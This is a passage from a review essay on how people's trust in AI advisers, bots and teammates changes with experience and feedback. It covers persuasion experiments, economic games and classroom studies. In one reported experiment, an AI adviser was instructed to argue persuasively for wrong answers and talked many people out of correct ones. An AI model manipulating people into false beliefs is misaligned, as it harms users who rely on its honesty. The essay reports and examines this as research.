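In one experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of people on the fifth question, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. In a second experiment, where participants never learned the correct answers, the two advisers persuaded 90% and 89%.

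These experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made it harder for the adviser to change the participant's answer to the fifth question. They used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows the share who gave up their correct answer.

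| Form of advice | Outcome feedback | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

In conversations, the adviser's record had a large effect when people received feedback (P < 0.001) and no significant effect when they did not (P = 0.35), and these effects differed significantly (P < 0.001). Because feedback was randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that it lets people learn how reliable an AI is.

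People who received no feedback could still sometimes recognise a bad argument. During the first four conversations, the adviser persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it argued for a true answer, but only 48% when it argued for a false one. But they did not carry their doubts over to the fifth question. Participants in the second experiment, who also had no feedback, rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken somewhat more often than the always-right one, yet followed both equally.

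Feedback did not protect people from a reliable adviser's mistakes. Two thirds of those who had watched it succeed four times let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned how often the adviser was right, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had instructed the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, so people may find it easier to notice an ordinary assistant's unintended mistakes.

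*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also provides limited evidence that learning depends on feedback. In this experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, participants received no explicit feedback and, in the aggregate, showed no learning over time. No comparison group received feedback, so the lack of learning could have other causes.

### A good record helped the AI more than it helped people

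Jones and colleagues also compared AI and human advisers. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the humans were other participants. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. The researchers called every partner "an advisor" and did not reveal which kind it was, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly, while those who talked to a human did no better than chance.

The AI persuaded people in 83% of all conversations and the humans in 65%. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded the participant 83% of the time and the humans 50%, so the AI did not start at a disadvantage. On the fifth question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while an AI that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which do not differ significantly. The adviser's record had a significantly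 larger effect for the AI (P = 0.002).

This does not show that people learn more readily about AI in general, because the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and the humans had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, which on 48% of trials was not the one they had chosen. A person who gives the right answer with a muddled explanation may seem lucky, whereas a fluent AI that gives the same answer seems to know the subject. People might also have learned more about human advisers who were real experts.

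The results also fit poorly with the idea that people forgive AI. Among people whose adviser was right half the time, 74% gave in to an AI at the first disagreement but only 55% did on the fifth question, compared with 50% and 45% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues report no test of whether those declines differ. If they do, the contrast with Tan and colleagues' game may come from what people were learning about their partner. A wrong answer to a physics question is evidence about ability, while keeping the money is evidence about intentions, which people may judge less harshly in an AI than in a person.

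### The reanalysis of 74 studies

Most research on people working with AI gives them little chance to learn. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 370 results from 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined those studies to see whether participants had a chance to learn how to use the AI.

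Only 10 studies gave participants outcome feedback, and three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice. None took place in routine work.

Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is how much the human and AI together outperformed whichever of them did better alone. The unit is standard deviations, and a negative number means that one of the two would have done better alone. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

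| Studies | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those where the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Across all studies, the evidence that feedback is associated with better results is weak. The data favoured an effect of feedback over no effect by only about 2.4 to 1. When the AI also explained its advice, the ratio was 21 to 1, although only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, compared with 148 that had explanations alone. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. Someone who reads a plausible reason but never learns the outcome may become more willing to accept bad advice.

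This compares different studies. None of the 74 varied feedback within a single experiment, so the studies with feedback may have done better because of their tasks, participants or AI systems. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. When they repeated the analysis controlling for other features of the studies, one at a time, the direction of the effect held in all 12 versions. That makes these other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the studies could differ in ways that nobody recorded.

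The true effects also varied widely across results, with an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, roughly three times the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it. One image-classification study supplies 48 of the results in the supplement's list of studies with feedback. That list includes 11 publications and 137 results, but the main text reports 10 studies and 98 results. It is unclear from the published files which count is right.

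Another weakness is that most studies averaged performance over all trials, including the early ones, when participants had not yet had time to learn. This probably makes feedback look less effective than it is. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could examine individual trials, people learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it.

Jones and colleagues' experiments provide some of the missing causal evidence, but they measured whether people followed advice. Berger and colleagues measured how well people and AI performed together. Neither group measured whether people wanted to keep working with the AI.

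### When the experience is its own result

Someone who wants to feel heard can judge the result directly, without being told the outcome. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the two for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference. The AI was a version of ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

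After one conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person (P < 0.001). Shi and colleagues conclude that a single conversation leads people to prefer the same kind of partner.

Based on the group sizes implied by the study's statistical tests, about 68% of those assigned to the AI had already chosen it before the conversation, so its share rose by only about 2 percentage points. Among those assigned to a human, the AI's share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from people who warmed to human strangers. The comparison is approximate because the first question was about this experience and the second was about future ones, but it suggests that contact can correct a low opinion of human partners as well as AI ones. People who talked to a stranger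 found them much less judgmental than they had expected.

Participants did rate the AI's emotional support about 0.9 standard deviations higher after talking to it than before. Afterward, those who had wanted a human rated its support as highly as those who had wanted the AI had rated it beforehand.

However, people's original preference affected how they experienced the conversation. The AI outscored human partners on empathy and enjoyment only among people who had asked for an AI. When another AI model scored the transcripts, it rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI (P = 0.98). An initial bias can therefore influence the evidence that is supposed to correct it when people judge the result by how it felt. This was harder in Jiang and colleagues' game, because 19 points were worth the same whether a human or an AI returned them.

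## When does the penalty outlast experience?

Selectors in the partner-selection game came to prefer bots within ten rounds. In other games, people kept treating partners labelled as AI worse than partners labelled as human over ten, twenty or fifty rounds. Researchers call this difference in treatment the machine penalty.

### Fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma online, in which a player who betrays a partner may lose that partner's cooperation in later rounds. Each participant played at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot. The bots ran on S++, an algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes continued betrayal. Some participants were told correctly whether their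 partner was a human or a bot, and others were told the opposite, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

People cooperated slightly more with bots (46% of the time) than with humans (41%), mostly because cooperation between humans fell as the game went on. But the label "bot" lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Bots drew more cooperation than humans did when they passed as human, and less when people knew they were bots.

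The label had no significant effect in round 1. Participants' odds of cooperating were 1.6 times as high with a supposed human as with a supposed bot in round 2, and 1.5 times as high in round 3. Both differences were significant after controlling for the partner's earlier moves. People may have treated bots and humans alike at first and then judged the bots more harshly. But the round 1 odds ratio was 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 1.5, so a penalty could have existed from the start.

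The label effect did not change significantly over the 50 rounds, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give no estimate of the change, so we can't tell how much fading the data rule out. When partners were truthfully labelled, people came to cooperate about as much with bots as with humans late in the game, because cooperation between humans had dropped while cooperation with known bots stayed at the same mediocre level.

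Before another 190 people played a known bot, the researchers told them that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. They behaved essentially the same as participants who didn't get this advice. The advice was probably sound, since participants who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (r = 0.58). But it was only one sentence, with no supporting evidence, so a demonstration might still work.

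Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* that "people just stuck to their prejudice". The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the main results include no measure of what participants expected their partners to do. Participants may have disliked cooperating with a bot, or they may have kept expecting it to betray them.

### Ten rounds of bargaining

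Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a lasting penalty in an experiment where every player was human but some were labelled as AI. They put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Players saw the other two players' labels but not their own, and the groups and labels stayed the same throughout.

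Any two players could make a deal by holding the same division of the points for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. All three could also agree. Each point's value fell from £0.255 at the start of a round to zero over two minutes.

In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by "Human" players. The researchers' model gave an estimated gap of £0.150 (95% confidence interval £0.112 to £0.188).

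Other players could cause this gap by leaving "AI" players out of deals or by giving them less within deals. "AI" players were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds and "Human" players in 88.2%. When they were in it, "AI" players earned £0.873 and "Human" players £0.996. Multiplying each difference by the average of the other quantity splits the gap in two:

exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 0.934 ≈ £0.044

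worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × 0.859 ≈ £0.106.

Exclusion therefore accounts for 29% of the gap and worse terms for 71%. An organisation that checked only whether AI agents took part in decisions would miss most of the gap. In an earlier experiment by Baranski and colleagues, women earned less than men in the same kind of game, but mostly because other players left them out.

"AI" players got worse terms starting with the opening offers. Players with one opponent of each label offered the "AI" opponent less. For example, those who appeared to others as human offered 3.3 points to the "Human" opponent and 2.4 to the "AI". Even when all three players joined the deal, "AI" players earned about £0.117 less.

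Godazgar and colleagues estimated that the gap changed by −£0.004 per round (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.004). At that rate, it would shrink from about £0.168 in round 1 to £0.132 in round 10. At the lower limit of the interval, it would shrink from about £0.204 to £0.096, and at the upper limit it would grow from about £0.132 to £0.168. The data therefore rule out a gap that steadily disappeared over ten rounds, but not one that halved.

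The average may also hide opposite trends. In groups with two "AI" players, the gap was 0.35 standard deviations over all ten rounds and 0.19 in the last five. In groups with two "Human" players, it was 0.59 over all ten rounds and 0.63 in the last five. The researchers present these figures only as description.

The opening offers are firmer evidence that experience can make the penalty worse. Among players who appeared as human, the extra amount they offered to "Human" opponents grew by 0.054 points a round (P = 0.003), from about 0.6 to 1.1 points over the game. Among players who appeared as AI, it did not change significantly. Players did not know their own labels, so this difference presumably arose from the mix of labels in their groups or from how others treated them.

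Half the groups read that "AI" players were autonomous agents, and half read that these players acted for people who had delegated their decisions. The gap was £0.160 with autonomous agents and £0.148 with delegated ones, which was not a significant difference. This is somewhat surprising, because *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found, with 1,198 participants, that people were more generous to a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. The bargaining experiment could not quite rule out a small benefit of that kind. But in the one-off games of Dvorak and colleagues, the penalty remained even though a real person received the money.

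Godazgar and colleagues report dropouts for all players together, not separately by label. If players with one label left more often after bad rounds, the estimated gap could be wrong in either direction. About 9% of players said they had doubted that the "AI" players were really AI, which probably made the gap smaller.

### Exploiting a partner who cooperates

A player may betray a partner because they expect betrayal, or because they expect cooperation and want to profit from it. Experience with a cooperative partner should reduce the first motive, but it could strengthen the second.

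Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, isolated the second motive with a one-off trust game. The first player could secure 30 points for each player or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chose either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. The second player already knew the first player had cooperated, so fear of betrayal could not affect the choice.

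In the United States, 75% of second players shared with a human partner but only 34% shared with an AI, even though 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate. Accurate beliefs about how an AI will behave don't remove this kind of preference.

In Japan, 66% of participants shared with a human and 56% with an AI, not a significant difference. The gap was significantly smaller than in the United States (P = 0.006). Karpus and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, but the data also fit a smaller penalty. The odds of sharing with an AI were 0.65 times the odds of sharing with a human (confidence interval 0.33 to 1.28, where 1 means no penalty).

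People who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI also reported less guilt in the United States than in Japan, rating it 0.7 and 2.5 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers collected the Japanese data in mid-2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the American data in an earlier experiment. Attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

Similar cooperation rates can hide this motive. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma and predicted what their partner would do. They cooperated 50.7% of the time with partners labelled human and 47.8% of the time with those labelled AI, which was not a significant difference. The table below combines these rates with the paper's breakdown of the betrayals.

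| What the participant did | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 51% | 48% |
| Betrayed a partner they expected to cooperate | 15% | 21% |
| Betrayed a partner they expected to betray them | 35% | 31% |

Participants were a little less afraid of the AI than of humans, but they exploited it more. A questionnaire that measured only whether people expected the AI to cooperate would have made it look better off than humans. Participants exploited AI partners most when the label also described them as female.

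People can keep exploiting partners they believe are machines through repeated play. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All were human, but in some groups the researchers told each participant that the other three were machines. Those participants put 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens into the common pot (95% confidence interval). The penalty remained when the game showed what each partner had contributed (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.8 tokens).

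Makovi and colleagues then let players pay to reward one another, punish one another, or do either. Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions, but a penalty remained. With both available, there was no clear evidence of a penalty (the interval ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens).

The researchers offer what they call an exploratory explanation, based on how people responded to rewards. People who had earned two or three rewards from partners they thought were machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether they could get the same reward for less. People who thought their partners were human did not. When punishment was also possible, this apparent testing stopped. Players punished one another in only 2% to 4% of possible cases, so the threat probably mattered more than the punishments themselves.

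### Why people learned to prefer bots in one game and not in others

The table compares the partner-selection game with three repeated games in which the penalty lasted.

| Game | Did "AI" partners behave better? | Could people compare partners? | Did treating the "AI" worse cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner selection (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes, they returned about 7 more points | Yes, the game showed both candidates' returns | Yes, about 7 points when a selector passed over a bot for a human |
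| Prisoner's dilemma (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues) | The bots did, at keeping cooperation going | No, each person had one kind of partner | Yes, but only over many rounds |
| Bargaining (Godazgar and colleagues) | No, all were human | Yes, in groups with one opponent of each label | No clear cost |
| Public goods (Makovi and colleagues) | No, all were human | No, all three partners had the same label | No, players kept what they held back |

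Being able to compare partners does not by itself explain the difference. Many bargaining players faced one "Human" and one "AI" opponent for ten rounds, and the gap remained. The lack of better behaviour from the "AI" players does not explain it either. If players had simply believed that AI bargains differently, ten rounds with "AI" players who bargained like people should have weakened that belief.

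The explanation that best fits the results is that the penalty lasts when people don't lose by it. Selectors who avoided bots earned less and could see it. In the bargaining game, players who made a two-person deal kept 5.4 of the 12 points with an "AI" partner and 5.3 with a "Human" one, which was not a significant difference. Offering "AI" players less therefore had no obvious disadvantage that would teach players to stop. These figures cover only completed deals, so players may still have lost time when others refused their low offers. In the trust game, participants even gained by betraying the AI, earning 30 extra points.

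People can sometimes exploit a kind AI with little consequence. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten prisoner's dilemmas, exchanging messages with a new partner before each one. Some knowingly played with agents run by GPT-4. Agents told to be cooperative kept all their promises, and participants rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. Yet participants cooperated with them less than with humans, by about half a standard deviation.

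Agents told to be fair while slightly favouring themselves sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. People cooperated with them about as much as with humans (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, P = 0.3). Wang and colleagues suggest that people treat a partner as a social equal when it stops cooperating with those who don't reciprocate. The results fit that idea, but the fair agents and the cooperative agents also differed in other ways, including how they wrote. People rated the cooperative agents well but did not treat them well, so ratings alone can't show whether a penalty has gone.

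### When mistrust makes the partner worse

In the prisoner's dilemma with bots, early mistrust also changed how the bots played. S++ starts with a target payoff equal to what each player earns when both cooperate. If it earns less, the target falls, and S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a bot, because they betrayed it more often. By the later rounds, some of the low cooperation with known bots may have been a fair response to how the bots were playing. The bots' changed play cannot explain the penalty in rounds 2 and 3, which remained after the researchers accounted for the partner's moves.

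A small difference in what people believe at first can lead to very different experiences. Suppose two players earn 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. The partner is one of two types. A reciprocator cooperates until betrayed and then always betrays, while a cheat betrays from the start. The player can either act as a reciprocator or always betray, with these expected totals:

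| Player's strategy | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 150 | 68 |
| Always betray | 105 | 85 |

If *p* is the player's estimate of the chance that the partner is a reciprocator, cooperating pays when

150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) > 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*),

which means *p* > 17/62, or about 0.27. Someone who puts the chance at 35% for a human and 20% for an AI will cooperate with the human and betray the AI. If both partners are reciprocators and the game lasts five rounds, the human cooperates five times out of five, and the AI cooperates once and then betrays four times. The player's low opinion of the AI now seems justified, although the two partners would have behaved identically if the player had treated them alike.

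The payoffs in this example come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which tested whether talking could help people avoid such a bad start. In the study, 234 students played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a GPT-5.2 chatbot they knew was an AI. The chatbot had no memory of earlier games and opened by cooperating in at least about 90% of games. Participants cooperated 49% of the time when they could not talk to it and 84% when they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one more percentage point.

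Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than others did with a human. The difference was borderline significant, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Experience may have helped even without conversation. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, although Anwar and Georgalos report no test of that rise.

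This experiment can't show that chat removes an existing penalty, because no participants played a human without chatting. In addition, the participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played the AI without chat or played a human were in Birmingham. A difference between the two student populations could easily account for 8 points, though it is unlikely to account for 35. The real AI also behaved differently from a human partner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labeling a partner as an AI.

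### What carries over to a team with a shared goal

In all these games, one player can gain at another's expense, but members of a human-AI team usually can't, at least in the work itself. Someone who withholds a file from an AI analyst gets a worse forecast, and so does the rest of the team. The exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about how people will treat an AI colleague during joint work.

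Some results from the games support this. Makovi and colleagues found no penalty in groups where participants thought that only one or two of their three partners were machines. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, the public goods experiment with one "AI" member in a group of four, ruled out any label effect larger than 5 tokens out of 100. One possible reason is that a player who holds back from a common pot hurts the human members as much as the machine. The same would be true in most teams with one AI member. However, players in that experiment saw only the group's total, and Makovi and colleagues' analysis of mixed groups was only exploratory.

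Team members' interests diverge when they divide a budget, share out dull work or decide whose plan to follow. The bargaining results apply more directly to these situations, especially if an AI agent negotiates for an absent colleague. That colleague might be represented in every decision and still get less each time, and nobody else would have a reason to notice.

People who expect little from an AI teammate may brief it poorly and then get the poor work they expected, so mistrust can sustain itself even without a conflict of interest.

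## Does trust rise or fall over weeks of working with an AI?

People sometimes expect too much of an AI at first and then lose trust in it. Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review distinguished robots from virtual agents, such as chatbots, and from embedded AI, which works unseen inside other software. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues summarise its finding that trust in robots tends to start low and rise, while trust in virtual and embedded AI commonly starts high and falls. On this pattern, colleagues would start out trusting an AI analyst that exists only as a name in a group chat, and then trust it less.

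Schmutz and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to decline in teams because people overestimate the AI at first, whereas trust in human-only teams builds over time. If both are true, the trust gap between human and AI teammates should widen with experience, rather than narrow as it would if the initial bias faded.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Schmutz and colleagues cite two works for the decline. One is Glikson and Woolley's review, so the two reviews don't independently support each other. Schmutz and colleagues also cite the second work for the finding that trust drops after poor performance, both in human teams and in teams with an AI. People ought to lose trust in a teammate that performs badly, but this doesn't mean they lose trust in one that performs well.

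Lockey and colleagues point out that some of the studies behind Glikson and Woolley's pattern equated trust with liking the AI, feeling attracted to it or having a good general opinion of AI. Someone can grow fond of a robot without becoming more willing to rely on it. They excluded studies that confused trust with such feelings, and reported from the remaining literature that familiarity and experience with AI systems help build trust.

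The spacecraft experiment doesn't fit the pattern either. Qin and colleagues found that trust in Alice, a voice without a body, rose over three sessions. Alice was also an expert that made few mistakes, which may matter more for trust than having a body.

### Abandoning a machine after seeing it fail

Researchers observed people losing trust in machines long before there were AI teammates. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003. People with no experience of an automated aid tended to assume that it was trustworthy, and some relied on it when their own judgment was better. After working with the aid, they trusted it less and tended to ignore it, even when it outperformed them.

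Dzindolet and colleagues then gave participants continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. The participants stopped neglecting the aid, even though they did not see its individual decisions.

An invented example suggests why the comparison could matter. A person judges 100 pictures and gets 80 right, while the aid gets 90 right. The person notices six of the aid's ten errors because the right answers seemed obvious. They notice almost none of their own 20, because they would have corrected any error they noticed. The aid therefore seems more careless to them than they are. Seeing a running score of 90 to 80 corrects that impression.

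In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Researchers now also use the term for a dislike of algorithms that people have never tried, which is closer to the label effect. More contact could reduce dislike that comes from unfamiliarity but strengthen dislike that comes from watching the algorithm fail.

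The timing of a failure may also matter. Lockey and colleagues cite research in which failures early in a person's experience with a system damaged trust more than later ones, as the counting model predicts. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) summarises experiments by Kahr and colleagues in which people made a series of legal decisions with AI advice. Their trust depended on when the errors came, how accurate the AI was, and what kind of explanation it gave.

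### A mistake and an apology

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) compared how people react to the same mistake by a human and by a robot. Forty people built figures out of blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Twenty worked with a person who was working with the experimenter, and 20 worked with Navel, a robot designed to look and behave somewhat like a human. The human teammate followed the robot's script, paused before answering as it did, and took questions only at the same points.

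The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left a block out of the instructions and then admitted the error was its own. Before the third round, it apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful. It then gave correct instructions. After each round, participants filled in a questionnaire that measured benevolence (whether the teammate cares about them), competence (whether it is capable) and trusting intentions (whether they are willing to depend on it). The table shows the average scores.

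| Measure | Teammate | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the apology and a correct round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall trust | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Trusting intentions | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
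| Trusting intentions | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by 1.31 points for the human and 0.33 for the robot. Guo had expected the robot to lose more trust, on the theory that people expect machines to be perfect. The mistake lowered both teammates' competence scores by nearly the same amount. The human lost more trust because participants had been much more willing to depend on the human at first. After the mistake, they were almost equally willing to depend on either (4.35 and 4.34).

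The robot's benevolence score rose by more than a point in the round when it made its mistake. One participant had complained after the first round that the robot didn't seem to care, while another liked that it had "wanted to shoulder the blame" for the mistake. Admitting a fault may have made the robot seem more considerate, or participants may have been getting used to it. The robot took responsibility before participants filled in the questionnaire, so the scores after the mistake also reflect the first step of the repair.

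The gap in overall trust narrowed over the three rounds, from 1.14 points after the first to 0.47 after the third in Guo's statistical model. Based on the published intervals for each group's change, the narrowing of about 0.67 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 1.2. This is better evidence of a shrinking gap than the spacecraft experiment provides. About 70% of the narrowing came from a rise in the robot's scores, and the rest from a slight fall in the human's.

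At the end, participants were still less willing to depend on the robot, by 0.75 points (95% interval 0.16 to 1.35), although they had come to see it as more caring.

Guo's estimates suggest that trust in the robot ended 0.48 points above its initial level (interval 0.11 to 0.85), while trust in the human ended 0.18 points below (−0.55 to 0.19). The second interval includes zero, so a full recovery of trust in the human is quite possible. This differs from Guo's summary, in which trust in the robot recovered to its initial level and trust in the human did not fully recover.

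The experiment can't show that the apology repaired trust, because every participant heard one and every teammate then performed perfectly. Trust might have recovered just as well after a correct round without an apology. A third group whose teammate performed well without apologizing would have tested this. Guo also recruited participants through personal networks, and a sister and several friends helped play the human teammate. Some participants may therefore have trusted the human more from the start for reasons unrelated to robots. All three rounds took place in a single visit, so the recovery may not have lasted.

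### Five weeks with an AI classmate

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine followed people for longer as they worked with a real AI teammate. They report on 17 teams of undergraduates who solved problems together in weekly text chats of about ten minutes. Each team included Alex Ivy, an AI run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covers the 48 students who agreed to share their data.

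Software monitored the conversation and prompted Alex to contribute without being asked when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or somebody fell silent. The platform limited Alex to roughly 30% of the turns so that it didn't crowd out the students. Alex kept the same role every week but did not remember individual students.

The researchers randomly gave each team one of two versions of Alex. Nine teams had a Cognitive Agent, which asked what-if questions and raised perspectives the group had missed. The other eight had a Supportive Agent, which invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions others had overlooked. The Supportive Agent could not propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

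Students rated the Supportive Agent less helpful in every session, by about 1.6 standard deviations on average (P < 0.001). These ratings may be accurate, since the researchers had forbidden the agent to help with the content of the task.

Within each team, ratings also varied from week to week, rising in sessions where Alex wrote more and falling in sessions where it wrote less (P = 0.0005). Students' trust in AI before the study predicted neither how helpful they found Alex nor how their ratings changed. After accounting for Alex's current behavior, the researchers found no evidence that earlier impressions of it carried over.

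Nixon and colleagues interpret this as calibration, but the amount Alex wrote is a poor measure of how good its contributions were. If students rated it higher just because it wrote more, a long-winded AI would get better ratings than a concise one that gave the same help.

A modest effect of earlier trust could also have gone undetected. With 48 independent people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant, and students in the same team are not fully independent.

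In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, trust in one AI recommendation did predict trust in the next. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove that impressions carry over, because a person who tends to give high ratings will give them every time. Timing may also explain the contrast, since an impression may last from one case to the next but fade over a week between classes.

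Students also rated their team's collaboration by answering three questions about whether the team combined ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent started with lower scores than the other teams and ended with higher ones (P = 0.015). Their use of positive words in the spoken reflections that students recorded after each session followed the same pattern (P = 0.017).

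So the teams thought increasingly well of their own collaboration but still found their AI teammate relatively unhelpful. The Supportive Agent may have gradually drawn out quieter students, as its designers intended, or the students may have bonded over a shared annoyance. Some called the agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that rated Alex least helpful improved the most (r = 0.64).

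That correlation is hard to interpret, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. Teams with the Supportive Agent gave lower ratings and improved more, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between the two groups. With 17 teams, its 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.23 to 0.86.

After the first session, the researchers revised Alex in response to the instructor's feedback. They loosened the restrictions on both versions and had separate software, rather than Alex's written instructions, determine when it spoke. The main analysis covers sessions 1, 2, 4 and 5. It excludes the third because of a technical fault and the sixth because its task prompt was much longer.

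Nixon and colleagues argue that the revision doesn't distort the comparison because both versions changed at the same time. That is a reasonable defence of the average difference in helpfulness, but it works less well for the crossing lines, because the Supportive Agent's teams started low in the only session with the old Alex. If the revision improved the Supportive Agent more than the Cognitive Agent, the Supportive Agent's teams could have moved ahead without any gradual effect of working together. Analysing only the sessions after the revision would help to test this, though only three would remain.

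The researchers noticed the pattern and tested it in the same data, so they call their tests robustness checks and leave confirmation to a future study. Since no team had a human in Alex's role, the experiment can't show whether students were biased against an AI teammate or whether such a bias faded.

### Trust over half an hour and over several years

Shorter studies suggest that trust can change within a single task. Nixon and colleagues describe a study by Duan and colleagues (2024) that measured trust before, during and after one collaboration and found that people revised their expectations of an AI teammate in response to its behaviour. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured trust more often. Its 302 participants each wrote an essay with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and before each new request they rated how much they trusted the model and how confident they were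 that they could finish the essay alone.

Trust generally rose as the conversation went on, while confidence generally fell. Half the participants spent less than 23 minutes writing. Nobody told them during the task whether the model's suggestions were any good, so their growing trust can't have come from outcome feedback. They may have judged the suggestions for themselves, been impressed by how fluent they were, or valued the help more as they felt less able to do without it. An essay has no single right answer, so it provides few of the obvious errors that led people to stop using the aid in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments.

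In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with the same AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. De Jong reports that the experts came to trust the system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's performance, but also on its transparency and consistency and on their own values.

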